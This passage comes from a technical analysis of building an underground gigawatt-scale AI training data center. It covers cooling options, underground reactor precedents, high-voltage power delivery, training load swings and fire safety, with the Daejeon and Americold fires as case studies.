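A rough calculation supports the slides. The lake covers 35 acres, according to the US Department of Energy, and is 4 to 8 feet deep, according to Computerworld, which gives a volume of 170,000 to 350,000 cubic meters. Computerworld puts the area at hundreds of acres, but the 35-acre figure is more reliable because the operator presented it. If the lake warmed by 30°C, it could absorb a gigawatt for 6 to 12 hours, or 3 to 6 MW for 90 days. Groundwater and the surrounding rock would absorb some additional heat. Computerworld gave the water temperature as 50°F (10°C) and the recent slides give about 57°F (14°C), but these figures are too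 rough to show that the lake has warmed.

A lake like this would be more useful to a large site as a buffer. It could take up part of the heat on a hot afternoon, and coolers on the surface could remove that heat at night.

### Groundwater and flooded mines

Flowing groundwater is a better heat sink than a still reservoir because it carries the heat away. Removing a gigawatt of heat takes 8 m³/s of water if the water can warm by 30°C. The Grasberg mine's main pumps can handle 1.26 m³/s, which would carry 158 MW at the same temperature rise, or about four-fifths of the heat in the 200 MW case. Most mines are far drier, and the operator would still have to discharge the warm water at the surface.

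Pumping the water back underground avoids that problem. Water moving through the pores of an aquifer, a layer of rock or sand that holds groundwater, reaches much more rock than heat conducted through a cavern wall. An aquifer 100 m thick and covering about one square kilometer could in principle store the heat of a 90-day gigawatt run. But getting the water in and out would be difficult. If each well yielded 0.1 m³/s, which would be very good, the site would need 80 wells to extract water and probably at least as many to return it. Minerals and fine particles also tend to clog the return wells.

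Temperature regulations are a further obstacle. The Netherlands, which has thousands of shallow aquifer systems for heating and cooling buildings, usually limits returned water to 25°C. Water that starts at 12°C could therefore warm by only 13°C, which more than doubles the required flow, to about 18 m³/s.

A large flooded coalfield might contain tens of millions of cubic meters of water in connected tunnels. But water follows the easiest route from the return point to the intake, so warm water could come back long before the rest of the mine had absorbed its share of the heat. An operator would have to measure these routes before relying on the mine's total volume. The lake at Boyers is the clearest working example of mine water cooling a data center, but it is hundreds of times too small for a gigawatt load.

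### Rivers, lakes and the sea

A river brings new water all the time. The flow that a gigawatt warms by 3°C is:

1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,180 × 3) ≈ 80 m³/s

The site could take in only part of the river, 24 m³/s, warm it by 10°C and return it. The river would be 3°C warmer after mixing. At the surface, this requires an intake with screens to keep out fish and debris, a pumping station, and an outfall that mixes the warm water with the rest of the river. Heat exchangers keep the river water separate from the clean water that goes into the caverns.

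Regulators usually limit both how much the water warms and its final temperature, because warm water holds less oxygen and can kill fish. Former European Union rules on freshwater fish allowed a rise of 1.5°C in salmon and trout waters and 3°C in waters with carp and similar fish, with upper limits of 21.5°C and 28°C. Many American states allow a rise of about 2.8°C (5°F) in rivers. Under the 1.5°C limit, a river would need a flow of 160 m³/s to absorb a gigawatt of heat.

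The upper temperature limit can be the harder one to meet. Once a river reaches it on a hot day, the site may not warm the water at all, however much is flowing. France's Golfech nuclear plant on the Garonne has had to reduce output or stop when the river approached 28°C. Low flow in the Meuse also stopped both reactors at Chooz B for over a month in 2020, according to Val d'Ardenne Tourisme, a tourist office and so a weak source. A planner therefore has to size the site for the river's flow in a dry summer, which may be a small fraction of the average.

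A lake on the surface loses heat to the air through evaporation, radiation and contact with the wind. As a rule of thumb, it loses 30 to 50 watts more per square meter for each degree its surface warms. With a 3°C rise, shedding a gigawatt takes 7 to 11 square kilometers of lake. Each square meter then gives off an extra 90 to 150 watts indefinitely. That is several times what a square meter of cavern wall absorbs during a single run, with a tenth of the temperature rise.

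The sea is the most dependable natural heat sink. The plant needs about the same flow as it would from a river, but tides and currents supply far more water to dilute the heat, and deep intakes stay cool in summer. Salt water corrodes ordinary steel, so the heat exchangers that touch it are normally made of titanium. Mussels or jellyfish can also block the intakes. A cavern near sea level on a rocky coast would avoid most of the extra pressure in its pipes.

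### Dry coolers and evaporative towers

Away from large bodies of water, the heat has to go into the air. Dry coolers, which are outdoor radiators with fans, do this without using water. Removing a gigawatt of heat with air that warms by 10°C requires about 83,000 m³/s of airflow, more than any set of tunnels could reasonably supply. That flow is manageable outdoors because the air only has to travel a few meters. Working against a pressure of 100 pascals at 60% efficiency, the fans would use about 14 MW.

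A large dry cooler can release roughly 1 MW at these temperatures, so the site would need about 1,000 of them plus spares. At 30 square meters each, they would cover 3 hectares, and perhaps twice that with enough space between rows to keep hot exhaust out of neighboring intakes.

Dry coolers are less effective in hot weather because they can bring water only to within about 6°C of the air temperature. If two heat exchangers stand between the surface and the racks, the surface loop has to supply water at 37°C, so dry coolers alone are enough only while the air is below about 31°C. A cavern level with the surface needs one fewer exchanger, which raises the limit to 35°C. In hotter air, the operator would need to use chillers or reduce the computing load. The hall's air coolers need colder water, so they would depend on chillers for much of the year in most climates.

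Evaporative towers can cool water below the temperature of the air. Warm water trickles through a stream of air and some of it evaporates, taking about 2.45 million joules with each kilogram:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 408 kg/s ≈ 35,000 m³ a day

At 150 liters per person, that is the household water use of about 230,000 people. The real figure is somewhat lower, because part of the heat leaves by warming the air. But evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators have to drain and replace some of the water before the salts build up. If they let the salts reach four times their original concentration, the replacement water adds a third, for a total of up to 47,000 cubic meters a day.

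Cooling towers would need only 0.54 m³/s of water, about 150 times less than the flow of a river that absorbed the same heat by warming 3°C. A stream, a city's treated wastewater or the drainage from a wet mine could supply it. The towers work worst in hot, humid weather, when the air can take up little more moisture.

Cooling towers at a fully buried site would have to draw their air through tunnels. They would need less air than dry coolers because water vapor carries much of the heat, but they would still need perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 m³/s, several times what the largest mines move. Cooling with outside air therefore means putting the coolers on the surface.

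| Heat sink | Gigawatt case | 200 MW case | Main surface equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock walls, 30°C rise over 90 days | 40 km² | 8 km² | None |
| Stored water, 30°C rise over 90 days | 62 million m³ | 12 million m³ | None if the water is underground |
| River, 3°C rise | 80 m³/s | 16 m³/s | Intake, pumps, outfall |
| Lake, 3°C rise | 7–11 km² | 1.3–2.2 km² | Intake, pumps, outfall |
| Sea, 10°C rise in the plant | 24 m³/s | 5 m³/s | Intake, corrosion-resistant exchangers, outfall |
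| Dry coolers | About 1,000 units | About 200 units | Coolers on 3–6 hectares, or about 1 hectare for 200 MW |
| Evaporative towers | 35,000 m³ of water a day | 7,000 m³ a day | Towers, water supply and treatment |

### Reactors inside rock

Nuclear engineers have already run heat sources of this size underground. The closest match in power is Chooz A, a French reactor in a hill beside the Meuse. According to the World Nuclear Association, it produced 1,040 MW of heat. It supplied the grid with 305 MW of electricity, so about 735 MW remained as waste heat. The reactor was connected to the grid in April 1967 and closed in October 1991.

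*Analyse du rapport de conclusions du réexamen périodique*, a review by the French nuclear regulator ASN, describes two main rock caverns at Chooz A, one for the reactor and one for its pumps, exchangers and other auxiliary systems. Steam passed through a linking chamber to a turbine hall outside the hill, where the pumping station also stood. The plant was therefore only partly underground, and the final transfer of heat to the river took place outside.

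*Le démantèlement de la centrale nucléaire de Chooz A* (Simonnet, 2017) reports that the Chooz A nuclear plant generated 38 billion kilowatt-hours over 24 years, about 60% of what it could have produced at full power. That is near the low end of the 60 to 80% of capacity that data centers typically use.

The Soviet Union built on a larger scale at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, where it put three plutonium-producing reactors in tunnels to protect them from an American nuclear attack. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) gives each reactor a design power of 1,450 MW of heat, later raised to 2,000 MW. These figures come partly from memoirs and are less certain than those for Chooz A. If all three reactors ran at the higher power at the same time, they produced 6,000 MW of heat inside the mountain, six times as much as in the gigawatt case.

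According to Rosatom Newsletter's *Plant inside the Mountain*, the first two reactors, AD and ADE-1, started in 1958 and 1961 and stopped in 1992. The third, ADE-2, ran from 1964 to 2010. (Diakov's table has ADE-2 starting in January 1961, probably in error, since Nuclear Engineering International gives December 1963.) All three drew cooling water from the Yenisei. AD and ADE-1 had once-through cooling, in which river water flows through the reactor and straight out again. ADE-2 also supplied heat and electricity to the town, and its power plant, with steam generators and heat exchangers, was underground too, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

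The Yenisei is an unusually good heat sink. It carries roughly 3,000 m³/s in that region, so even 6,000 MW of heat would warm it by about 0.5°C once the water had mixed.

These reactors show that operators can keep a gigawatt of heat moving out of rock for decades. But their heat came out at much higher temperatures than a computing site's would. Chooz A's heat left the hill mainly as steam. Each kilogram carried about 2 million joules, nearly 50 times as much as a kilogram of water that warms by 10°C, so roughly half a tonne of steam a second was enough. The gigawatt case needs 24 tonnes of water a second. The water in the once-through reactors could also get very hot. Diakov reports an outlet temperature of 95°C for a similar reactor on the surface at Mayak, in the Urals. With a 75°C rise, removing a gigawatt takes only 3.2 m³/s. Chips cannot run that hot, so a computing site has to move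 far more water and has less margin on a summer day.

Computers are easier to cool than a reactor in one respect, because they stop producing heat as soon as the power goes off. The fuel in Chooz A would still have released about 60 MW just after a shutdown and needed cooling long afterwards.

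## Can a gigawatt of electricity be brought in?

Hydropower companies send several gigawatts out of a mountain, and the same equipment can carry power in. At 400 kilovolts (kV), one cable circuit would supply the gigawatt case, with a second as a spare. The conversion equipment near the racks takes up more room than the cables. Synchronous training also causes sharp swings in demand, which could disturb the grid.

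### A hydropower station in reverse

The Xiluodu hydropower station on the Jinsha River in southwest China has 18 generators of 770 MW each, or about 13,900 MW in total. T&D World's *Gas-Insulated Lines Deliver the Power* (2015) describes how transformers in chambers alongside the two generator halls raise the voltage, and seven circuits carry the electricity through tunnels just above the transformers and up vertical shafts 475 and 480 m high to the surface. Each circuit carries about 2,000 MW on average, twice what a one-gigawatt site would need. Transformers work in both directions, so a computing site could use the same layout to bring power down and lower its voltage.

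The circuits at Xiluodu are gas-insulated lines. Each of a circuit's three phases runs through an aluminum tube inside a larger, earthed tube, and sulfur hexafluoride gas insulates one from the other. According to *High voltage at the world's tallest dam* (2014), such lines can carry up to 5,000 amperes at up to 550 kV. They suit places where a lot of power has to pass through a narrow space. The gas is much heavier than air and would collect in low places if it leaked, so an underground site needs detectors and ventilation there.

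At Xiluodu, crews welded the lines' outer tubes together in 11.5 m sections and aimed for three or four joints a day. A 480 m shaft would need about 125 joints per circuit, which would take five to six weeks at that rate. Dust inside one vertical section caused an electrical breakdown during testing, and the engineers stress that the shaft must be completely waterproof.

High-voltage lines can also run through long tunnels. Hitachi Energy supplied 1,000 kV gas-insulated lines for a tunnel under the Yangtze estuary, where the water is 5.4 km wide. Fitting the switchgear, the breakers that disconnect a circuit when something fails, may be harder. *Innovative GIS Substation Design Solutions for Overcoming Engineering Challenges in Hydroelectric Project* (2026) describes a 400 kV substation for an underground hydroelectric station in the Himalayas and lists very limited space, equipment on several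 levels and poor access among the problems. Designers of a new computing site could plan a larger chamber, but an old mine might not have one.

### How many cables?

For a three-phase supply, the current in each phase is:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

The gigawatt case requires about 1,440 amperes at 400 kV (1,000,000,000 ÷ (1.732 × 400,000)) and about 2,620 amperes at 220 kV. These figures are for current and voltage that rise and fall exactly together. In practice the current might be about 5% higher.

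A large cable with a copper conductor of 2,500 square millimeters typically carries 1,500 to 2,000 amperes in a ventilated tunnel. A gigawatt therefore needs one circuit of three such cables at 400 kV, or two circuits at 220 kV. With one spare circuit at either voltage, the site can keep running while another circuit is under repair. The circuits should run through separate tunnels, for the same reason as the cooling pipes.

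Gas-insulated lines would have more capacity than the site needs. Poehler (2010) describes a buried 400 kV line near Frankfurt airport. It has two circuits of 1,800 megavolt-amperes each, so either one could supply a gigawatt. Ordinary cables are probably the simpler choice unless the shaft is very deep.

The operator could instead keep the main transformers on the surface and send power down at 34.5 kV, a common voltage for distribution within large data center campuses. Delivering a gigawatt at that voltage takes 16,700 amperes per phase. If each cable carries 800 amperes, the site needs 21 circuits plus spares.

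| Voltage | Current per phase, gigawatt case | Circuits needed, without spares | Heat from the conductors | Current per phase, 200 MW case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kV | 1,440 A | 1 | 70 kW per km | 290 A |
| 220 kV | 2,620 A | 2 | 115 kW per km | 525 A |
| 34.5 kV | 16,700 A | 21 | 960 kW per km | 3,350 A |

The heat comes from the conductors' resistance:

heat = 3 × circuits × current per cable² × resistance

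The table assumes a resistance of 0.011 ohms per kilometer for the two higher voltages and 0.024 ohms for the thinner 34.5 kV cables. Including another 30 kW per kilometer lost in the insulation and metal sheaths, the 400 kV supply would release about 200 kW of heat along a 2 km tunnel, or 0.02% of the power it delivers. Air flowing at 17 m³/s could remove that heat while warming by 10°C. The surrounding rock alone could absorb it for a year, with the tunnel wall warming by about 17°C.

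The 34.5 kV cables would release nearly 2 MW of heat over the same distance, and removing it would take about 160 m³/s of air or a water-cooling system. Thicker cables or more circuits would reduce the heat but take up more of the tunnel. This voltage therefore suits the 200 MW case, which needs only five circuits, or a gigawatt site a few hundred meters inside a hillside. For a longer route, it makes more sense to bring 400 kV to the caverns and put the main transformers in a separate chamber. The transformers would release perhaps 3 to 5 MW of heat, which a water circuit could carry away. Baihetan has a similar layout, with its transformers in separate caverns and its overhead lines starting from take-off yards on the surface.

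This equipment is useful only if the grid has power to spare. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands have paused new applications for large connections. A surface data center would face the same problem.

### From the substation to the chip

The voltage has to fall from 34,500 volts to about 1 volt on the way to a chip. Today, local transformers usually reduce it to 415 or 480 volts. The power then often passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to cover short interruptions. Power supplies in the racks convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and converters on the circuit boards lower the voltage again.

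*How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) uses manufacturers' data to calculate the losses in the last steps of power conversion. At full load, converting 240 volts of alternating current (one phase of a 415-volt supply) to 400 volts of direct current is 98.5% efficient. The step down to 51 volts is 98% efficient, and the last step to 1 volt is 93.6% efficient. Together, the three steps deliver about 90% of the power that enters the rack.

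The next table applies these figures to the gigawatt case, as if all 770 MW of IT power took this route. The losses in the first three rows are assumptions based on typical equipment.

| Stage | Voltage | Heat | Likely location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | 400 kV to 34.5 kV | 3–5 MW | Surface or a separate chamber |
| Local transformers | 34.5 kV to 415–480 V | About 10 MW | Next to the halls |
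| Central UPS, if there is one | Unchanged | About 30 MW | Next to the halls |
| Rack power supplies | 240 V AC to 51 V DC | About 27 MW | In the racks |
| Final converters | 51 V to 1 V | About 48 MW | Next to the chips |

The last two rows are already part of the IT power, so they do not add to the gigawatt, but they show where the heat appears. Cold plates can collect most of the heat from the final converters, though a UPS or transformer next to the hall may release its heat into the air. Leaving out the central UPS would eliminate its heat and free a good deal of floor space.

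The planned move to 800-volt direct current would reduce the current inside the racks, save copper and avoid some of this heat. Song and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of 45% less copper than with 415-volt alternating current. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) cites another NVIDIA figure, that fewer conversion steps could raise overall efficiency by up to 5%. If the full 5% were achieved, the gigawatt case would produce roughly 40 MW less waste heat for the same computing.

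The floor space this takes depends on where the conversion happens. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes three arrangements. The first uses a separate power rack of about 660 kW next to the computers. Supplying all the accelerator racks in the gigawatt case would take at least 1,000 of these, or 2,600 if each served only two computer racks. At 5 square meters each, they would occupy 5,000 to 13,000 square meters. The first version is also air-cooled, so it would add roughly 10 MW to the heat in the halls.

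A second arrangement puts a power center of up to 2 MW at the end of a row. Deployment is expected no earlier than late 2027. The third uses larger blocks of about 4.8 MW, each fed at medium voltage and housed in an outdoor container. The gigawatt case would need 160 of these blocks for its IT power, plus 40 more if there is one spare for every four in use.

Leaving "outdoor" equipment on the surface is impractical if it is far from the underground halls. A 4.8 MW block delivers 6,000 amperes at 800 volts. Keeping the loss below 3% over 1 km would take two copper bars, each with a cross-section of 10,000 square millimeters, weighing about 180 tonnes together. 160 blocks would need nearly 29,000 tonnes of copper, three times the weight of all the racks. The blocks would therefore have to stand in side chambers close to the racks. At an assumed 60 square meters each, including access, 200 blocks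 would need 12,000 square meters, which fits within the space already allowed for power and cooling equipment.

Solid-state transformers could shrink the blocks. They convert power electronically at a high frequency, which allows a much smaller transformer core than the grid's 50 or 60 cycles a second. The smaller size matters more in a cavern than on open land because the builder has to excavate every cubic meter. But Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, say the devices must become more reliable before they can fully replace conventional transformers. Huntington and Tu say most commercial models accept only about 15 kV, less than half the usual campus voltage, and they expect the next generation around 2029. A site designed today would do better to plan for conventional transformers.

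### Why training power rises and falls

In synchronous training, the accelerators draw close to full power while they calculate and may fall close to idle while they exchange results. These swings in power use happen at the same time across the accelerators, whereas those from the thousands of unrelated tasks in an ordinary data center average out.

In the gigawatt case, the accelerator racks draw about 675 MW. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* reports that a rack can go from about 30% to 100% of its power and back within milliseconds. If every rack did this together, demand would swing by about 470 MW. If only the GPUs are counted, which use roughly 40% of the site's power, the swing would be about 280 MW. Running the calculation and the exchange at the same time reduces the swing further, so these estimates apply to a site that does little to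 smooth its load.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, analyzed power readings from a large training job on H100 chips. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Such fluctuations can cause trouble well below a gigawatt. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) notes that Meta had problems with them on a 24,000-chip cluster that drew about 30 MW.

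Utilities have also recorded these swings. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) cites a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion that showed a pattern repeating about 0.4 times a second. People first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of 14.7 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, but it came from a data center's UPS units, not the rhythm of training. Smoothing the computers' demand would therefore not remove every risk. According to the same review, a chip's power can change within microseconds, but its power supply slows the resulting change in the facility's load to about 50 milliseconds.

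These rhythms matter because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and small pushes that match one can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues place the natural frequencies of long transmission lines below 1 cycle a second, those between neighboring generators at 1 to 2.5, and those of turbine shafts from about 7 upward. Repeated twisting at a shaft's natural frequency can crack it. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation across the grid with a swing of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. It caused no serious disruption, but a gigawatt training run without power smoothing could produce a larger swing.

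When a training job starts, fails or saves its progress, the site's demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts a second, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). Song and colleagues report that Alberta's grid operator limits changes in large loads to 10 MW a minute, and Denmark's limits them to 60 MW a minute. At those rates, a gigawatt site would take 100 minutes to reach full power in Alberta and about 17 minutes in Denmark.

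### Smoothing the load

One remedy is to give the chips extra work whenever the real calculation pauses. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that fills the gaps with matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training. It could keep power near the maximum while slowing the real job by less than 5%. But the extra multiplications produce nothing useful, and a fault in them could crash the training run.

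NVIDIA's newer chips can do something similar in hardware by keeping their power at or above a chosen floor. With the floor at 90% of rated power, a simulation of the real training job used 10.5% more energy. The chips' demand could still vary by at least 20% of their rated power, because they can briefly exceed that rating. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the job would need a further measure.

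In a cavern, the cooling system must also remove all that wasted energy as heat, which raises the average load on the pumps and the final heat sink.

Storing energy avoids this waste. Capacitors or batteries charge while the chips are idle and discharge while they calculate, so the grid supplies close to the average power. For a 130 kW rack that swings between 30% and 100%, storage has to absorb about 45 kW for half of each cycle and supply it for the other half. At one cycle a second, that takes 23 kilojoules. At 0.2 cycles a second, it takes about 114 kilojoules, or around 160 kWh for all 5,200 accelerator racks. Supplying the whole site for five minutes would take about 500 times as much.

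Current capacitors can smooth some of these power swings. Each 18.3 kW power supply in NVIDIA's first power rack stores 1,200 joules, so the eight units that a 130 kW rack needs would store about 10,000 joules. If all of that energy were usable, it could smooth the full swing at 2.4 cycles a second or faster. Slower swings would need more capacitors, batteries or a power floor. Batteries store more energy, but capacitors are better suited to such frequent cycling. At one cycle a second, a 90-day run would charge and discharge the batteries 7.8 million times.

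Sudden stops need far more storage. If a fault idled all the accelerator racks and demand fell by 470 MW, meeting a limit of 60 MW a minute would mean absorbing a shrinking surplus for nearly eight minutes:

½ × 470 MW × 7.8 minutes ≈ 31 MWh

At a ramp rate of 10 MW a minute, the batteries would have to absorb about 184 MWh. At 100 watt-hours per kilogram, they would weigh more than 1,800 tonnes. The chips could use some of the surplus by running meaningless calculations, unless the fault had disabled them or their cooling. NVIDIA places the large batteries at the grid connection, which can be on the surface for an underground site. Only the capacitors and small rack batteries would then be in the halls, and the greatest battery fire risk would be outside.

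Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the racks with power limits on the chips, and adding large batteries as sites grow. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data center near Atlanta, reports a similar mix of extra computing, chip power limits and on-site storage. A cavern could use all three, since none of them requires an ordinary building.

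### How much backup does training need?

A training run can stop during a power cut and resume from its last saved checkpoint, whereas banks and hospitals need their computers to keep running. If a 90-day run lost two hours to each of ten outages, including repeated work, the total would be 20 hours, or just under 1% of the run.

Microsoft has already acted on this reasoning. Its Atlanta site relies on a dependable grid connection and has no generators, UPS or duplicate power feeds for its GPUs. The company says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which would mean about 13 minutes without power in 90 days. A training run would lose more time than that, because restarting the job after each interruption also takes time.

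A data center that can pause its work may also get a grid connection more easily. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found room for 76 GW of new load on the American grid if a small part of demand could pause at peak times. They also report that interruptible work, such as the main phase of training, is worth less than a tenth as much per megawatt-hour as computing that a customer needs immediately. A developer racing to finish a model might still resist long pauses, since thousands of expensive chips would sit idle.

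An underground site needs some backup power that a surface building doesn't. If the main supply fails, fans must still provide fresh air and clear any smoke, and drainage pumps must keep water out. Lights, communications and lifts have to work until everyone is out. The cooling pumps should keep running briefly to remove the heat left in the equipment. Even if all 30 MW of pumps needed backup, these systems would probably need around 50 MW in total, a twentieth of the site's power. Batteries would supply them until the generators started.

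Twenty 2.5 MW diesel generators could supply 50 MW of backup power, while backing up the full gigawatt would take 400. Splitting the 20 generators between two separate entrances on the surface would protect against losing one cable route.

### Generating power on site

Burning fuel underground would bring back much of the ventilation problem that liquid cooling solves. A gas power station that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 2,500 MW of fuel to produce 1,000 MW. Natural gas releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram and needs at least 17 kg of air per kilogram to burn completely:

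2,500 ÷ 50 × 17 ≈ 850 kg of air a second

Gas turbines take in two to three times this minimum because the extra air keeps the gas from getting hot enough to damage the blades. A typical flow would be 2,000 to 2,500 kg/s, or 1,700 to 2,100 m³/s, close to the maximum fresh air supply of the Gotthard road tunnel. The exhaust leaves at around 600°C and takes up about three times as much space, so its tunnels and chimneys would have to be larger and withstand the heat.

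Diesel engines would use somewhat less air, perhaps 1,400 m³/s for a gigawatt, but they would still need large exhausts and engine cooling. Any exhaust leak could fill the caverns with carbon monoxide. Burning the fuel would also add 1,500 MW of waste heat, though with turbines most of it would leave in the exhaust. It makes more sense to put either kind of generator on the surface and run a cable down to the computers.

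A hydropower station beside the caverns would avoid combustion and could help with cooling. One of Baihetan's 1,000 MW units could supply the gigawatt case. More than 500 m³/s of water passes through the unit, and absorbing all the site's heat would warm that water by only about 0.5°C. However, many rivers could not keep such a unit at full power in the dry season. A 90-day run could fit into the wet months, but using the site all year would require a large reservoir or a strong grid connection.

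Nuclear power needs no air for combustion and does not depend on rainfall, but it makes the heat problem much larger. Chooz A produced 305 MW of electricity, which would have been enough for the 200 MW case. At that plant's efficiency of about 29%, a gigawatt of electricity would take about 3,400 MW of reactor heat. The power plant would release 2,400 MW of this as waste heat, and the computers would release the other 1,000 MW. A river would need a flow of roughly 270 m³/s to absorb all of it with a 3°C rise, compared with 80 m³/s for the computers alone.

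Either kind of plant would still benefit from a grid connection. Without one, the plant's generators would have to absorb any swings in the training load that the storage did not smooth out, and a fault in a single large unit would stop the run. A reactor would also need a separate power supply to keep cooling its fuel after a shutdown.

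## Can a fire be contained and people get out?

Fire would not rule out an underground cluster if the builders keep large batteries and transformer oil away from the computers, divide the halls with fire walls and provide two separate ways out. These measures add a few percent to the digging. Without them, one fire could end the training run, because smoke and heat cannot easily escape underground.

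### Why a fire is worse in a cavern

In a surface building, hot smoke eventually escapes through windows or the roof, and firefighters can spray water from outside. *Special Challenges* (Goonan, 1999), a talk on fire in records storage published by the US National Archives, describes a 1996 Chicago warehouse fire. Goonan thinks crews saved the rest of the building by tearing down an outside wall, which released the heat and let them reach the flames. Crews in a cavern have no outside wall to tear down. Smoke and heat spread until nobody can stay inside. Firefighters have no safe base, and the cavern may stay closed for months.

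Smoke usually blinds people before it burns or poisons them. *Fire Protection for Underground Research Facilities* (Priest, 2015) describes simulations for a planned particle accelerator in which smoke blocked people's view before any other hazard became dangerous. To stay ahead of the smoke, people had to walk at about 1 m/s near the fire and 0.7 m/s farther away. Those are ordinary walking speeds, but only people who leave at once and know the way will keep ahead. *MO Firefighters Rescue Group Trapped by Cave Fire* (The Kansas City Star, 2018) reports that workers in an underground warehouse drove about 200 m, crashed and could not find their way out through the smoke.

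Priest also presents simulations from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In these simulations, a 5 MW fire in a tunnel heated the gas to almost 300°C and cut the oxygen to 16.5%. The air 200 m away was only a little above 50°C, but people in the smoke could see almost nothing.

Firefighters often have to enter by the routes everyone else is using to leave. CERN's fire crews generally try to approach with the ventilation behind them, so it blows smoke away from them.

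Fire can also damage the roof. Water in the rock or sprayed concrete turns to steam and the hot surface expands, so pieces break off, sometimes violently. This is called spalling. Builders can reduce it by mixing plastic fibers into the concrete, because the fibers melt and leave channels for the steam. In a four-hour fire, the worst heat gets only 20 or 30 cm into the rock, so most of a 5.75 m roof bolt stays cool. Loose pieces could still fall, so an engineer would have to inspect the roof before anyone returned to work.

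### What would burn

A computer rack is mostly metal. If a tenth of its 1.36 tonnes can burn (mainly circuit boards, plastic and cable insulation), the halls hold about 27 kg of fuel per square meter. Goonan gives about 340 kg per square meter for paper records stacked seven feet high, and estimates an hour of intense fire for every 49 kg per square meter. By that rule, a computer hall would burn for about half an hour and the records for about seven hours. Overhead cables would lengthen the computer fire somewhat.

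Transformer oil is more dangerous. It caused the most severe fires in the accelerator study, although the largest tank there held only 380 liters. A main transformer for a gigawatt site might hold 50 tonnes of oil. If that oil spilled into a 50-square-meter pool, it could burn at about 80 MW for nearly eight hours, given enough air. The water-glycol mixture in the racks does not normally burn, but the glycol can if the water boils off. Some immersion-cooling oils are also flammable.

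Lithium-ion batteries can keep heating without any outside air. Damage or overheating can start reactions inside a cell that release heat, and the heat speeds up the reactions. This process, called thermal runaway, can spread from cell to cell. The cells also give off toxic, flammable gas, which can explode if it collects in a closed room.

### The Daejeon data center, 2025

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded on the fifth floor of a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. Technicians had disconnected a backup battery module to move it to the basement, according to pv magazine Australia's *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’* (2025). The batteries were more than a year past their recommended ten-year life. In early October, police were investigating possible negligence in the relocation work but had not yet established the exact cause (Lee, *Police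 raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire*, 2025).

About 170 people with 63 vehicles needed 9 hours and 50 minutes to control the main fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. Crews used gas because large amounts of water could have damaged the data. RTHK (2025) reports that the extreme heat also kept them from attacking the fire aggressively. They took almost 22 hours to put it out completely.

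The fire destroyed 384 battery modules and directly damaged 96 computer systems, but all 647 systems at the site went offline. The government had to restart the 551 systems that were not directly damaged in sequence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that only 73 services were working again nearly three days after the fire began. The government expected repairs to the damaged core systems to take up to a month.

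This happened in a surface building that a large fire service could reach by road. The same batteries inside a cavern would have been harder to reach, and their smoke would have been harder to remove.

### The Americold warehouse, 1991

Americold ran a cold store in a former limestone quarry of about 69 hectares in Kansas City, Kansas. On December 28, 1991, a fire broke out in one of the store's two main areas, and the local fire department could not put it out. A contractor sealed off the area and pumped in carbon dioxide. On January 10 the fire seemed to be out, so the operators let air back in, but it burned for another four months. The main facts here come from the Kansas Supreme Court's decision in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. Americold Corp*.

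Sealing was reasonable because flames need oxygen, but material deep inside a pile can smolder with very little. The surrounding rock carries heat away slowly, so the material stays hot and can flare up again when air returns. The Seattle Times' *Tainted Food Used After Fire* (1993) reports that smoke spread through miles of passageways and contaminated food in the store's other main area, which never caught fire.

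The tenants claimed about $66 million in damages. They alleged that the site had no sprinklers, an inadequate alarm, improper openings in its fire walls and no ventilation that could have stopped the smoke from spreading. They also said employees waited almost an hour before calling the fire department. The court was deciding an insurance dispute, so it did not rule on these claims. *An Economic Analysis of the Fire at Americold* (Glass, 1994) observes that the size of such facilities makes them economical but also makes a disaster more damaging.

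A computer hall holds far less fuel than a warehouse full of food and packaging, so a fire there should not last four months. Smoke could still spread just as far if the halls shared openings or air ducts.

### Keeping the fire small

The most useful precaution is to keep large batteries out of the halls, because most other defenses are much less effective against battery fires than against cable fires.

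| Defense | Burning cables and plastics | Lithium-ion battery in thermal runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Separate location | Removes fuel from the halls | Keeps the fire and gas away from the computers |
| Fire walls | Contain the fire for hours | Contain the heat, but the room also needs explosion vents |
| Early detection | Leaves time to cut the power | Gives a warning, but cutting the power may not stop the reaction |
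| Inert gas | Puts out flames | Puts out flames without cooling the cells |
| Water mist | Cools the fire and displaces oxygen | Slows the spread, but may not reach the burning cells |
| Reduced oxygen | Makes ignition unlikely | Does not prevent runaway |
| Smoke extraction | Helps keep exits visible | Also removes toxic and explosive gas |

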